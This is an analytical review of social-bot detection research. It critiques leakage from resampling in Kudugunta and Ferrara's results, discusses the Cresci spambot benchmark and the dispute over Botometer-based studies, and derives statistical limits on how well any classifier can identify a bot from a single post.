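The first is leakage. SMOTE may create a training example from a tweet that later goes into the test data, so the classifier is trained on information from the test. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) warns that the resulting score reflects memory of the training examples rather than performance on new ones. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured the effect on data about telephone customers, where 2.8 customers stayed for each one who left. The tweets have a similar ratio, with 2.4 human tweets per bot tweet. Applying SMOTE before the split raised the F1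 score for departing customers by 13.1 percentage points across ten kinds of classifier. About 36% of the artificial training examples were interpolated from test customers.

The second problem is that ENN deletes the hard cases from the test. Suppose 1,000 test tweets all have the same six counts, and 700 come from people and 300 from bots. A classifier has to give them all the same label, so it can be at most 70% accurate. If each tweet's three neighbours are drawn more or less at random from this group, ENN deletes about 78% of the bot tweets, because most of their neighbours are human, but only about 22% of the human tweets. That leaves roughly 549 human tweets and 65 bot tweets, so a classifier that labels them all human is now 89% accurate, even though it hasn't improved.

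Kudugunta and Ferrara don't say how they split the data or whether they resampled it first, but their results suggest that the test data were resampled. With Tomek links, accuracy and AUC differ by at most 0.0001 for all four classifiers. An AUC computed from yes-or-no predictions is the balanced accuracy, which equals ordinary accuracy when the two classes are the same size, as they are after SMOTE. If the test data were still 71% human, the two would be this close only if each classifier were almost exactly as accurate on bots as on people, which is very unlikely for all four.

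If the Tomek test data contained artificial tweets, the ENN test data probably did too, and ENN would have removed many of the difficult tweets. Evidence from other datasets also makes a real improvement of this size unlikely. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six kinds of classifier and resampling only the training data, and found a median change in AUC of zero. They also report that the results in the 2004 paper that introduced SMOTE's combinations with ENN and Tomek links showed no median gain over plain SMOTE. Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it is a common mistake, which they found in 46 of the 110 published applications of SMOTE and related methods that they checked in full.

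The AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 without resampling is therefore the safer estimate of how well the six counts identify a bot from one tweet. The doubt about resampling doesn't apply to the network that combined these counts with the tweet's text, because Kudugunta and Ferrara state that they did not oversample the counts for it.

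## Advanced bots and the failure of average-pattern methods

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Twitter, paid annotators and published detectors could recognise three groups of social spambots. Kudugunta and Ferrara cite these experiments to support their use of the word "ineffective".

### Three groups of social spambots

A candidate for mayor of Rome hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated accounts to publicise his policies. Each account had a stolen photo and an invented biography and location. The accounts tweeted a few times a day, mostly quotations from famous people, songs and YouTube videos. They had thousands of followers, most of them genuine. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted him within minutes.

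Some people thought these accounts were genuine. *Social Fingerprinting*, a companion paper by Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), notes that dozens tried to start a conversation, usually by replying to a quotation, but none got an answer.

A larger group of 3,457 accounts spent months promoting Talnts, a phone app for hiring writers, photographers and other artists. Most of their tweets were harmless, but an occasional tweet mentioned a particular user and suggested buying the paid version of the app. The last group, 464 accounts, posted links to Amazon products among harmless tweets.

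"Advanced" therefore describes how well these accounts were disguised, and has little to do with their ability to write. Much of their material was copied, and the Rome accounts couldn't hold a conversation. When one of them retweeted the candidate, the text was the same as when a genuine supporter did.

Because the accounts looked human individually, Cresci and colleagues labelled them by comparing each with all the others for shared behaviour. About half of the accounts that had retweeted the candidate turned out to be spambots, as did 89% of those that had tweeted suspicious Amazon links. Two postgraduate students labelled both groups, and a doctoral student settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.824 for the Rome accounts but only 0.351 for the Amazon accounts, so the Amazon labels are less certain. For the human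 accounts, the team sent random Twitter users a simple question and kept the 3,474 who answered.

### What Twitter and human annotators missed

Years after these accounts first appeared, Cresci and colleagues checked which of them still existed. The survival rate was 95.2% for the Rome retweeters, 96.1% for the Talnts promoters and 99.6% for the Amazon advertisers, against 96.5% for genuine accounts. Twitter had suspended none of the Amazon advertisers, but it had suspended 99% of a group of simple bots that sent people scam links and 73% of the fake followers the team had bought from online shops.

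An account's survival on Twitter is an imperfect measure of how well it is disguised. Of the older spammers Yang and colleagues collected for their detector, 88.9% were also still on Twitter, even though academic detectors could recognise them. Twitter may have put more effort into removing scams than advertisements.

In a more direct test, 247 people from 42 countries classified accounts as spambots or genuine. They were recruited through CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. At least three people judged each account, and the majority verdict was taken as the answer. That verdict was correct for 91% of the older spambots, which advertised jobs, and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the social spambots (328 of 1,393).

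The 91% partly reflects how the researchers chose the annotators. They kept only people who correctly answered more than 70% of a set of test questions about older spambots and genuine accounts. They also paid annotators ten US cents for every five accounts, which gave them little reason to inspect each account for long. Neither point explains why the same people did so much worse on the social spambots.

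The 24% figure combines groups with very different detection rates. Annotators caught 51% of the Amazon advertisers but only 8% of the Rome retweeters. Since they also flagged 8% of the genuine accounts, they couldn't tell the Rome retweeters from people at all. They were judging whole accounts, which gave them far more information than a single tweet would.

Cresci and colleagues misread Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people, when they conclude from a value of 0.007 that the annotators rarely agreed about the older spambots. If each annotator independently recognised 82% of these bots, majority votes of three would be right 91% of the time and any two annotators would agree about 70% of the time. Kappa would still be zero, because two people who each answer "spambot" 82% of the time would agree that often by chance.

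### How an average-pattern method works

An average-pattern method summarises each account's writing as a set of typical values and compares accounts by those values. The detector by Clark and colleagues, which flags accounts far from the human average, is one example. The method that Cresci and colleagues tested comes from Miller, Dickinson and Deitrick (2014), in *Twitter spammer detection using data stream clustering*. It treats spammers as anomalies among ordinary users, and works roughly as follows:

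1. Compute 126 features for each account from its profile and tweets. Of these, 95 are "one-gram" features, which measure how often single units of text occur. The ASCII code has 95 printable characters, so the units are probably characters such as "e" and "!".
2. Treat the 126 numbers as the coordinates of a point, so that accounts with similar numbers lie close together.
3. Group the points with two clustering algorithms. One builds on k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The other builds on DBSCAN, which joins points in crowded regions and leaves isolated points out.
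4. Treat accounts that lie far from the clusters of ordinary accounts as likely spammers.

Suppose exclamation marks make up 1% of the characters in ordinary tweets and 5% in advertisements. An account that posts only advertisements averages 5% and stands out. If nine of its ten tweets are copied quotations, it averages 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, a rate common among people. The more human text a bot copies, the closer its average moves to the human one. Even less of the Rome retweeters' text could expose them as bots, because a politician or his staff had presumably written the tweets they promoted.

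### The benchmark

Cresci and colleagues built one test set from the Rome retweeters and another from the Amazon advertisers, each with about as many genuine accounts as bots. They left out the Talnts promoters. They reimplemented the detectors by Yang and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, and Ahmed and Abulaish, and submitted accounts to the public BotOrNot service (later Botometer). The table gives the published MCC for each method. The balanced accuracy is the average of the published shares of bots and of people labelled correctly, with one correction explained below.

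| Method | Rome: MCC | Rome: balanced accuracy | Amazon: MCC | Amazon: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own removals | 0.252 | 0.55 | 0.046 | 0.50 |
| Human annotators | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.72 |
| BotOrNot | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.738 | 0.93 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.043 | 0.52 | 0.287 | 0.63 |
| Miller and colleagues | 0.059 | 0.53 | -0.043 | 0.48 |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | 0.886 | 0.94 | 0.847 | 0.92 |
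| Digital DNA | 0.952 | 0.98 | 0.867 | 0.93 |

Miller and colleagues' method did no better than chance. It flagged 640 accounts as bots in the Rome set, of which 355 were bots, and 304 in the Amazon set, more than half of which were people.

Cresci and colleagues attribute the failure to the text features. They argue that social spambots tweet much the same content as people, so a method that relies mostly on content can't separate the two. This explanation is plausible, but they scored only the complete system, so their results don't show how well the 95 text features would work without the other 31.

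The clustering step may also be at fault. Anomaly detection relies on spammers being rare and unlike other accounts. Here, bots made up half of each test set and closely resembled each other, so they could have formed a dense cluster and been classed as normal. Ahmed and Abulaish's method originally put every account into a single cluster, and its high scores come from a version in which Cresci and colleagues replaced the clustering algorithm. They don't report trying the same change on Miller's method.

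The detector by Yang and colleagues, as rebuilt for the benchmark, also failed, although it relies on an account's relationships, the timing of its tweets and its level of automation rather than on text. Trained on its original data, it missed 83% of the Rome retweeters and 59% of the Amazon advertisers.

BotOrNot's F-measure (F1 score) was 0.288 on the Rome set and 0.761 on the Amazon set. The Amazon score understates how well the tool did, because F-measure and MCC both depend on the share of bots, and BotOrNot's published scores are consistent only if about 13% of the accounts in its Amazon test were bots, rather than half. The tool identified 95.0% of the Amazon advertisers and correctly classified about 91.8% of the people. The paper gives 98.1% for the people, but this must be an error, because the overall accuracy of 92.2% can't be lower than the accuracy on both classes. The other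 scores are consistent with 91.8%, which is also the figure for the Rome set.

On an even mix of bots and people, those rates would give an MCC of about 0.87, as good as the best methods in the table. BotOrNot, which examines accounts one at a time using more than 1,000 features, including parts of speech, failed on the Rome retweeters but did well on the Amazon advertisers. This may be because accounts that post shopping links have more in common with the older spammers in its training data. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that detectors of this kind fail against advanced bots in general.

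### Two methods that compare accounts with one another

Ahmed and Abulaish use only seven features, all of them statistics on an account's links, hashtags, mentions and retweets. The program computes the distance between every pair of accounts. Suppose two bots average 0.30 and 0.31 links per tweet and both average 0.10 mentions, while a person averages 0.10 links and 0.40 mentions. The distance between the bots is 0.01, and the distance from the first bot to the person is

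$$\sqrt{(0.30-0.10)^2+(0.10-0.40)^2}\approx 0.36$$

The program then builds a network in which each account is a node and the weight of each connection depends on this distance. A community-detection algorithm divides the network into groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than to accounts outside the group.

With the replacement algorithm, the method caught 94% of the bots in both sets. It uses some of the counts that Kudugunta and Ferrara list as usual features of content-based detectors, and summarises them for each account, much as an average-pattern method does. A program can evidently use these counts to expose advanced bots if it looks for groups of accounts with the same habits. Cresci and colleagues warn that the method might not work on bots that behave differently, such as fake followers, because its features happen to match what these spammers did.

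Digital DNA, which the team behind the benchmark invented, turns an account's history into a string of letters without using the words of the tweets. A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, so three tweets, a reply, a tweet and a retweet become AAACAT. The program then looks for long strings that many accounts share.

The measure of similarity is the longest common substring, an unbroken run of letters that appears in every string. WASHINGTON and RINGTONE share INGTON. (The tweet dissimilarity that Clark and colleagues use allows gaps, whereas this measure doesn't.) For every number *k*, the program finds the longest substring that at least *k* accounts have in common. Take five invented accounts with eight tweets each:

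- ATTATTAC
- CTTATTAA
- AATTATTA
- ACCACATC
- CACCTACA

| At least *k* accounts | Longest shared substring | Length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ATTATTA | 7 | |
| 3 | TTATTA | 6 | -1 |
| 4 | AT or TA | 2 | -4 |
| 5 | A | 1 | -1 |

The length never increases as *k* grows. It falls most steeply between three and four accounts, so the program splits the set there and labels the three accounts that share TTATTA as spambots. The other two share only short fragments with the rest, as people's accounts usually do.

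This version needs no labelled examples. In the Rome set it caught 963 of 991 bots and wrongly flagged 18 people. In the Amazon set it wrongly flagged no one but missed 66 of 464 bots. When Cresci and colleagues used labelled accounts to choose the splitting point, the MCC for the Amazon set rose from 0.867 to 0.940.

They also tried alphabets based on what a tweet contains. The simplest uses one letter for plain text, another for tweets with one kind of element (such as links or hashtags), and another for tweets with several kinds. Its MCC on the Rome set was 0.915, slightly below the 0.952 for tweet types. An earlier paper on the technique, *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016), also concludes that a tweet's type is more useful than its content for finding the Amazon advertisers.

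These scores may be higher than the method would achieve elsewhere, for two reasons. The researchers labelled the bots by looking for similar timelines, which is also how digital DNA detects them, so the test partly measures agreement with the labelling procedure. The test sets were also half bots, and when the team mixed bots into a set of 5,000 accounts at rates from 1% to 10%, the method did worse the fewer bots there were. Human accounts can also resemble each other. Anyone who only retweets has a string made entirely of Ts, as does a bot that only retweets.

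Still, operators find it hard to avoid synchronised behaviour, because the accounts in a network serve a common purpose. *Detecting Malicious Social Bots* (Cresci, Grimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a shift in the field away from supervised detectors that analyse one account at a time.

Neither method can judge a single post. One tweet's digital DNA is one letter, which it would share with millions of other tweets.

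### What the 2018 claim can take from the benchmark

Kudugunta and Ferrara call average-pattern methods in general "proven ineffective". Later in the paper, they say the 2017 study found that "simple textual features" don't work against these bots, and they cite Miller's paper as the example of such features. So the evidence for the claim is that one method, reimplemented by another team, failed on two groups of bots.

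That result justifies some doubt about averages. An operator can bring an account's average close to a person's by copying enough human text, and the Rome retweeters and Amazon advertisers did copy human text. But "proven" is too strong, because the test never separated the effect of the text features from that of the profile features or the clustering.

The benchmark provides even less evidence about the other features that Kudugunta and Ferrara mention. It did not test part-of-speech tags on their own or tweet dissimilarity. For these features, their paper cites only the review by Ferrara and colleagues. One of the two best methods was in fact based on statistics about hashtags, links and mentions.

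All the detectors in the benchmark classified whole accounts, often with more than a thousand tweets each, so failing at that task doesn't imply failing on single posts. Dilution, for instance, disguises an account's average but not an individual advertisement, though the copied quotations are still hard to recognise.

The benchmark also left out the Talnts promoters, which make up 70% of the bot accounts in Kudugunta and Ferrara's data but only 12% of the bot tweets.

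### Whether researchers have mistaken people for bots

The computer scientist Gallwitz and the data journalist Kreil argue in their 2019 opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, that there is no evidence that social bots exist. By social bots they mean humanlike accounts programmed to influence political discussion.

They made the detailed case three years later. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object first to the usual way of estimating how many bots take part in a debate, which is to run the accounts through Botometer and count those above a threshold. A classifier that minimises errors should label an account with features *x* a bot if

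$$p\cdot P(x\mid \text{bot})>(1-p)\cdot P(x\mid \text{human})$$

where *p* is the share of bots among all accounts. But *p* is the number that these studies want to find out. If an account's features are four times as common among bots as among people, the probability that it is a bot is 80% when half of all accounts are bots, and 41% when 15% are. The same account falls on different sides of a 50% threshold depending on what the researcher assumed at the start. This is a sound objection to counting flags, though it has less force if someone checks a sample of the flagged accounts and corrects the count.

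Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts known to be human or automated. In April 2018 it gave 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score above the usual threshold for bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because its developers had added these accounts to the training data. But the tool still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 61% of the openly automated accounts listed by Botwiki, a catalogue of bots.

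Gallwitz and Kreil's more important tests used accounts that published studies had counted, or would have counted, as bots. Keller and Klinger (2019), in *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, had reported that the share of bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold, and it classified 51.8% of the followers, or 270,572 accounts, as bots. They ordered these accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and inspected the resulting 109 by hand. They found no social bots after looking at the tweets, the timing, the apps used to post and the conversations with other users.

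More than a fifth of the 109 had posted only one tweet. The researchers found that any new account scored close to the maximum after its first tweet, so a tool designed for whole accounts gave a confident and usually wrong answer from a single post. One of these users had only asked Microsoft for help with her account. Other people had just been inactive for a long time, or had let a game post their score.

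For the second check, Dunn and colleagues shared the list of 197,971 accounts they had counted as bots in a study of tweets about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil examined 121 of them and found no automation in 116, many of which doctors, researchers and health organisations ran under their real names. The other five used some automation, for example to post job openings or to retweet a hashtag about green energy, but none spread criticism of vaccines. At least two people were on the list because they had retweeted a post containing the word "vaccinations" that sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

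They conclude that they have "yet to see a single credible example" of a malicious social bot, meaning an account that pretends to be a person and is run to manipulate public opinion.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, reply to these criticisms. They are not neutral: four of the six wrote the 2017 benchmark, and the other two helped develop Botometer. They make several objections:

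- Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector and condemned a whole field, including methods that look for groups of similar accounts.
- Public figures often have staff who run their accounts, so they aren't typical users.
- The criteria for a bot changed during the study. Accounts that post news headlines automatically counted as human, as did accounts that repost from other apps, while suspended accounts were sometimes left out and sometimes treated as human.
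- Platforms have removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, and other removals matched researchers' findings independently.

The objection to testing only one detector is correct, and relevant here because the Rome retweeters were found through their shared behaviour, not through Botometer. The point about public figures applies to Congress and the Nobel laureates but not to the 109 party followers or the 121 accounts from the vaccine study. Those two samples came from the kind of research in which people use Botometer.

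The complaint about changing criteria is partly justified, because Cresci and colleagues count any partly automated account as a bot. A few accounts in the two samples might meet that definition, such as the local party branch that reposted from Facebook and Instagram. Most wouldn't, and an account that openly belongs to a party branch isn't a social bot in the sense of posing as a person. The removals are better evidence that the accounts broke the rules than that software ran them, since platforms also remove fake accounts that people run by hand.

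The samples are too small to show that there were no social bots. Finding none among 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged followers. Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected accounts one at a time, the same approach that led the 2017 annotators to accept 92% of the Rome retweeters as genuine. They looked much more carefully than people paid two cents an account, and there is little doubt about an account they traced to a named doctor, but there is more about an anonymous account that posts quotations and the occasional retweet.

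The Rome retweeters seem to be the kind of example that Gallwitz and Kreil say they have never seen. The accounts had stolen photos and invented lives, and a firm working for a politician used them to make his tweets look more popular. The 2022 paper doesn't discuss them. The evidence that software ran them is indirect. It is mainly that hundreds of accounts retweeted the same man within minutes, which independent supporters would hardly do every time.

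Advanced bots have existed, and many of the accounts that researchers have counted as bots were people. It is unclear how common advanced bots are. Cresci and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows how many bots belong to the networks already found, or how many networks remain hidden, and that it is therefore impossible to build a dataset representing all of them. Good results on the three groups of 2017 show only that a detector can recognise the habits of a few operators, all of whom had already been caught.

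## How much one post can reveal

Whatever the 2017 benchmark shows about particular detectors, a more general argument suggests that the text of one post is often not enough to recognise an advanced bot:

1. Advanced bots publish many posts that people wrote or could have written.
2. The text of such a post carries no mark of the bot, because a person could publish exactly the same words.
3. A classifier that reads only the text must give both versions the same score, so it can't identify the account from the post.

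The quotations and other harmless posts from social spambots support the first premise. The last step is also sound, for the same reason that no text classifier can tell a copied joke from the original. But the conclusion applies only to posts without a mark, so it limits a detector less when more of a bot's posts have one.

### A ceiling for every text classifier

Suppose that a share *e* of a bot's posts are telling, meaning that their text points to a bot, and that its other posts have the same mix of texts as people's posts. If *h*(*s*) is the probability that a random human post has the text *s*, and *t*(*s*) is the same probability for a telling post, then the probability for a random bot post is

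$$b(s)=(1-e)\,h(s)+e\,t(s)$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. For any set of texts *A*,

$$b(A)-h(A)=e\,[\,t(A)-h(A)\,]\le e$$

so the distance between the bot's posts and people's posts is at most *e*. It equals *e* if people never publish telling posts.

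A detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it clears. If *A* is the set it flags, then *b*(*A*) is its recall and *h*(*A*) is its false positive rate, and the first can exceed the second by at most the TV distance. This is a form of Le Cam's lemma, which Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state in terms of errors: the false positive rate and the share of missed bots add up to at least 1 − TV. Balanced accuracy is one half plus half the difference between recall and the false positive rate, so

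$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}\le\frac12+\frac{e}{2}$$

If only 5% of a bot's posts (an invented figure) can be distinguished from human posts by their text, no text classifier can have a balanced accuracy above 52.5%, however much training data it has. Guessing gives 50%. The best possible classifier would flag the distinguishable posts and clear everything else, which would catch 50 of every 1,000 bot posts.

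There is a similar bound for AUC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that for any two distributions of text,

$$\text{AUC}\le\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

"Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" proves a limit on how well any detector can separate two kinds of text. The limit depends on the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The paper deals with machine-written and human-written text, but the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it also covers bots that copy human posts. If the distance between single posts by bots and by humans is 0.05, no detector that uses only the text of one post can have an AUC above about 0.55. An AUC above 0.9 requires a distance of more than 0.55.

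The best possible AUC for the bot described above is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525, slightly below this ceiling, because its telling posts outrank every human post but its other posts do no better than chance. Reaching 0.55 would also require 5% of people's posts to be of a kind the bot never publishes. The bot is therefore a counterexample to Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that the best detector, which flags a text if a machine is more likely than a person to have produced it, attains the AUC bound for any pair of distributions. That detector does attain the bound on balanced accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues claim only that some pairs of distributions reach the AUC bound.

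The bound also implies a minimum distance between the bot and human posts for any given detector score. Kudugunta and Ferrara report 95.53% accuracy from the text alone, on data in which 29% of the tweets came from bots. If every error was a missed bot tweet, their network missed about 15% of the bot tweets, which requires a distance of at least 0.85. Any other division of the errors requires a larger distance. Assuming the test data had the same proportions, most of the bot tweets therefore can't have been indistinguishable from the human tweets. The difference may have come from the language, the subjects or the particular accounts collected, rather than from automation.

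### Which posts carry a mark

The formula assumes that a bot's unmarked posts have the same mix of texts as people's posts, which is a stronger assumption than that people wrote them. Suppose quotations make up 30% of a bot's posts and 3% of people's. People wrote all of these quotations, yet a detector that flags every quotation has a balanced accuracy of (0.30 + 0.97)/2 = 0.635. A post that a person could have written can therefore be evidence that the account is a bot, though not proof.

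An operator can remove this evidence by copying ordinary users' posts at random, so that the bot's mix of posts matches theirs. *BotArtist* (Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues, 2023) notes that new bots can still evade text-based detectors by sharing content stolen from genuine users.

Verbatim copies are the clearest example of what a single post can't reveal, because a detector has to find the original among other posts to expose one. *Evolving Bots* (Na, Cho and Shin, 2023) searched 22.5 million YouTube comments for bots that copied or adapted popular comments. These bots kept their scam links on their profile pages, so the comments themselves looked harmless. The researchers grouped similar comments on the same video, then checked the profiles of the accounts in these groups for links to scam sites. This meant visiting the profiles of 2.46% of the 12.5 million commenters, and it exposed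 1,134 bots.

Similarity between comments was not enough to identify bots without the profiles. In a hand-labelled sample, about 36% of the comments the researchers' filter flagged were ordinary, since people often write similar things under a video. When two comments match, their dates show which is the copy, but their text does not. The bots typically copied comments that were about two days old. Likes are also a clue, because the originals averaged 707 and the bots' copies 27. But YouTube ranked the bot's copy above the original in about a fifth of cases, so many viewers would have seen the copy first.

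The argument also applies to retweets, such as those of the Rome accounts. If bots retweet more often than people, the fact that a post is a retweet is at most weak evidence that a bot posted it.

Scam messages are different because few people publish them, so the second premise fails and *e* is close to 1. The simplest bots that Cresci and colleagues collected, for example, mentioned a user, invited them to claim a cash prize and gave a link. Even so, a detector may have to look beyond the text to see where the link leads. Of the 72 scam campaigns that Na and colleagues found on YouTube, 24 used link shorteners, which hide the destination, and those 24 ran 57% of the bots. A person can also send scam links by hand, so the message is better evidence of a scam than of a bot.

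How much one post reveals about a bot that fills in a fixed template depends on the detector's training data. Suppose a bot posts "Now hiring: nurse in Leeds, apply today". If the training data contained other posts from the same template, a classifier can recognise this one immediately. If not, the post looks like something a recruiter typed, and the template becomes visible only when another post repeats it.

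The argument for a limit therefore doesn't apply to bots that use a known template, send obvious scams, or generate every post with a program whose style differs from people's. Whether posts written by LLMs differ enough to be detected is an empirical question. The argument also doesn't apply to detectors that use data beyond the text, such as the number of replies a post received.

For the bots it does cover, the operator largely chooses *e*. The YouTube scammers brought *e* close to zero by moving the link from the comment to the profile, but each victim then had to click twice, first on the profile and then on the link.

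### Evidence from several posts

Rare telling posts are a much smaller obstacle for a detector that can read an account's history. If each post is independently telling with probability *e*, the chance that *n* posts include at least one is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

The table uses the invented figure of 5% again and assumes that people never publish telling posts.

| Posts read | Chance of at least one telling post | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
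|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 70.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Chakraborty and colleagues make this point in reply to the pessimistic reading of the AUC bound. They argue that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples, and their motivating example is a Twitter account suspected of being an AI bot. For *n* independent texts, the distance between the two distributions approaches 1 exponentially:

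$$\mathrm{TV}_n=1-\exp\left(-nI+o(n)\right)$$

Here *I* is the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily the two sources can be told apart, and *o*(*n*) is a term that becomes negligible relative to *n*. As long as the sources differ at all, *I* is positive and more texts help. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results. They don't conflict, because the limit for one text still holds and the reply's result applies to detecting bot accounts rather than classifying single tweets.

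The number of posts a detector needs depends on how a bot's posts differ from people's. Suppose a bot uses an exclamation mark in 55% of its posts and people use one in 50% of theirs. The TV distance for this feature is 0.05, the same as for the bot with 5% telling posts. But a detector needs about 1,080 posts to reach a balanced accuracy of 95% from the exclamation marks, compared with 45 for the bot with telling posts. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a requirement that grows with 1/TV². This matches the exclamation mark example, where halving the difference quadruples the number of posts needed. When the bot has telling posts that people never publish, halving their share *e* only about doubles the number needed.

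A post that looks automated can come from a person. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when refusing requests. Some bots had posted these refusals automatically. But when the researchers checked 100 of the 9,112 accounts that had used the phrase, 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. The researchers identified a network of 1,140 bots because the accounts also linked to the same three suspicious websites.

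These bots had posted about 150 tweets each on average, and 1,205 of their combined tweets revealed them as bots. That is about 0.7% of their output, so a detector looking only for such tweets would need to check about 98 of the bots' tweets to have an even chance of finding one. The true rate for bots of this kind was probably lower, because the search could only find accounts that had posted at least one such tweet.

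If people also publish posts that look automated, a detector has to count an account's suspicious posts rather than flag the account after the first one. Suppose such posts make up 6% of a bot's posts and 1% of a person's, and that posts are independent. Over 100 posts, 63% of people will publish at least one. Flagging accounts with at least three would catch 94% of the bots and wrongly flag 8% of the people.

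### Where independence fails

Posts from one account usually aren't independent, and sometimes reading more of them doesn't help. Suppose 5% of all bot posts are recognizable as bot posts because one bot in twenty publishes only recognizable posts, while the other nineteen only copy ordinary people. A detector then has a 5% chance of catching a random bot, whether it reads one post or a thousand, and its balanced accuracy stays at 52.5%.

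In a less extreme case, the telling posts come in bursts. If a bot advertises in runs of ten posts and then behaves normally for a while, 100 consecutive posts contain roughly as much information as ten independent ones, so the chance of finding a telling post drops from 99.4% to about 40%.

Chakraborty and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that texts are independent in their main result, then extend the result to texts that fall into groups, such as sentences on the same topic. The number of texts required grows with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence within them. But the extension still treats the groups as independent of each other, so it doesn't help if every post reflects the same choice by the operator, such as copying only one person.

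Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, measured how detection of the bots that Yang and Menczer had found improves with more posts per account. They scored each post with a detector of machine-written text and averaged the scores for each account. The AUC was 0.72 for one post, about 0.97 for 20 posts per account and 0.989 for all available posts. If the scores had been independent and normally distributed with equal spread, 20 posts would have given about 0.995. One would expect this shortfall if an account's posts resemble each other, so that a person whose style looks artificial in one post tends to look artificial in the next.

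The gain is still large, and it appeared on real bots that the detector had not seen in training. However, Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that these bots had openly identified themselves as bots and predate language models of today's quality, so detectors may do considerably worse on newer ones.

### What a flag means when bots are rare

Even very good detectors lose precision when bots are rare. Suppose a detector catches 96% of bot posts and wrongly flags 4% of human posts. The table shows how it would classify 10,000 posts. The shares of bot posts are illustrative, not estimates for any platform.

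| Share of posts from bots | Bot posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,800 | 200 | 96% |
| 5% | 480 | 380 | 56% |
| 1% | 96 | 396 | 20% |

In every row, a flag multiplies the odds that a post came from a bot by 0.96/0.04 = 24. In the last row, for example, the odds rise from 1:99 to 24:99.

Public datasets contain a much larger share of bot posts than this. Shevtsov and colleagues counted 3.80 million bot tweets among the 6.64 million in cresci-2017, which includes the social spambots and simpler bots. On that dataset, the same detector would have a precision of 97%. In TwiBot-22, a later dataset of a million accounts, bots published 7.0 million of the 88.2 million tweets, and the detector's precision would be 67%. Researchers assembled both datasets to train and test detectors, so neither share is an estimate of how common bot posts are in an ordinary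 feed.

Na and colleagues found about one scam bot per 11,000 YouTube commenters, though they describe their count as a lower bound. If scam bots wrote the same proportion of comments, only about one in 460 flagged comments would be from a scam bot.

If the detector's errors were independent, a second flag on the same account would raise the odds that it is a bot by another factor of 24. If 1% of accounts were bots, two flags would bring the probability to 85%. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a detector that mistakes someone's style for a bot's is likely to do so again. Treating any single flag as proof would also mislabel many people who post a lot. With independent errors, 98% of people would have at least one of their first hundred posts flagged.

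Lowering the false positive rate can improve precision more than raising recall does. A detector that flags only the most obvious posts might catch 5% of bot posts and wrongly flag 0.1% of human ones. Its balanced accuracy would be only 52.45%, just under the ceiling for a bot when 5% of its posts are telling. But if 5% of all posts come from bots, its precision would be 72%, compared with 56% for the detector that catches 96%. A platform could use it to remove some bot posts, though it would miss 95% of them.

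## Neural networks that read one tweet, and what their scores measure

Kudugunta and Ferrara's neural network detected bots with 95.5% accuracy from the text of a single tweet, which is their best evidence that one post can be enough. But a network can use any difference between two sets of tweets, including differences unrelated to automation.

### From a tweet to a verdict

The program first simplifies the tweet. It replaces each link, hashtag, user name and number with a tag that records only the kind of item, and common emojis with tags such as "smile" or "heart". It changes words in capitals to lower case and adds a capitals tag after them. Another tag marks stretched words such as "sooo". The invented tweet "HAPPY birthday @anna, 30 today! #party" becomes nine items: "happy", a capitals tag, "birthday", a user tag, a comma, a number tag, "today", an exclamation mark and a hashtag tag.

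This step makes the Amazon advertisers' links look like any other links and the Rome candidate's user name look like any other user name, so the network can't succeed by memorising them.

Each item then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that represents a word. The vectors come from GloVe ("global vectors for word representation"), a method that gives similar vectors to words that tend to appear near the same other words, so "coffee" is close to "tea". Kudugunta and Ferrara used a ready-made set computed from tweets. With 50 numbers per vector, the birthday tweet becomes nine vectors in the original order.

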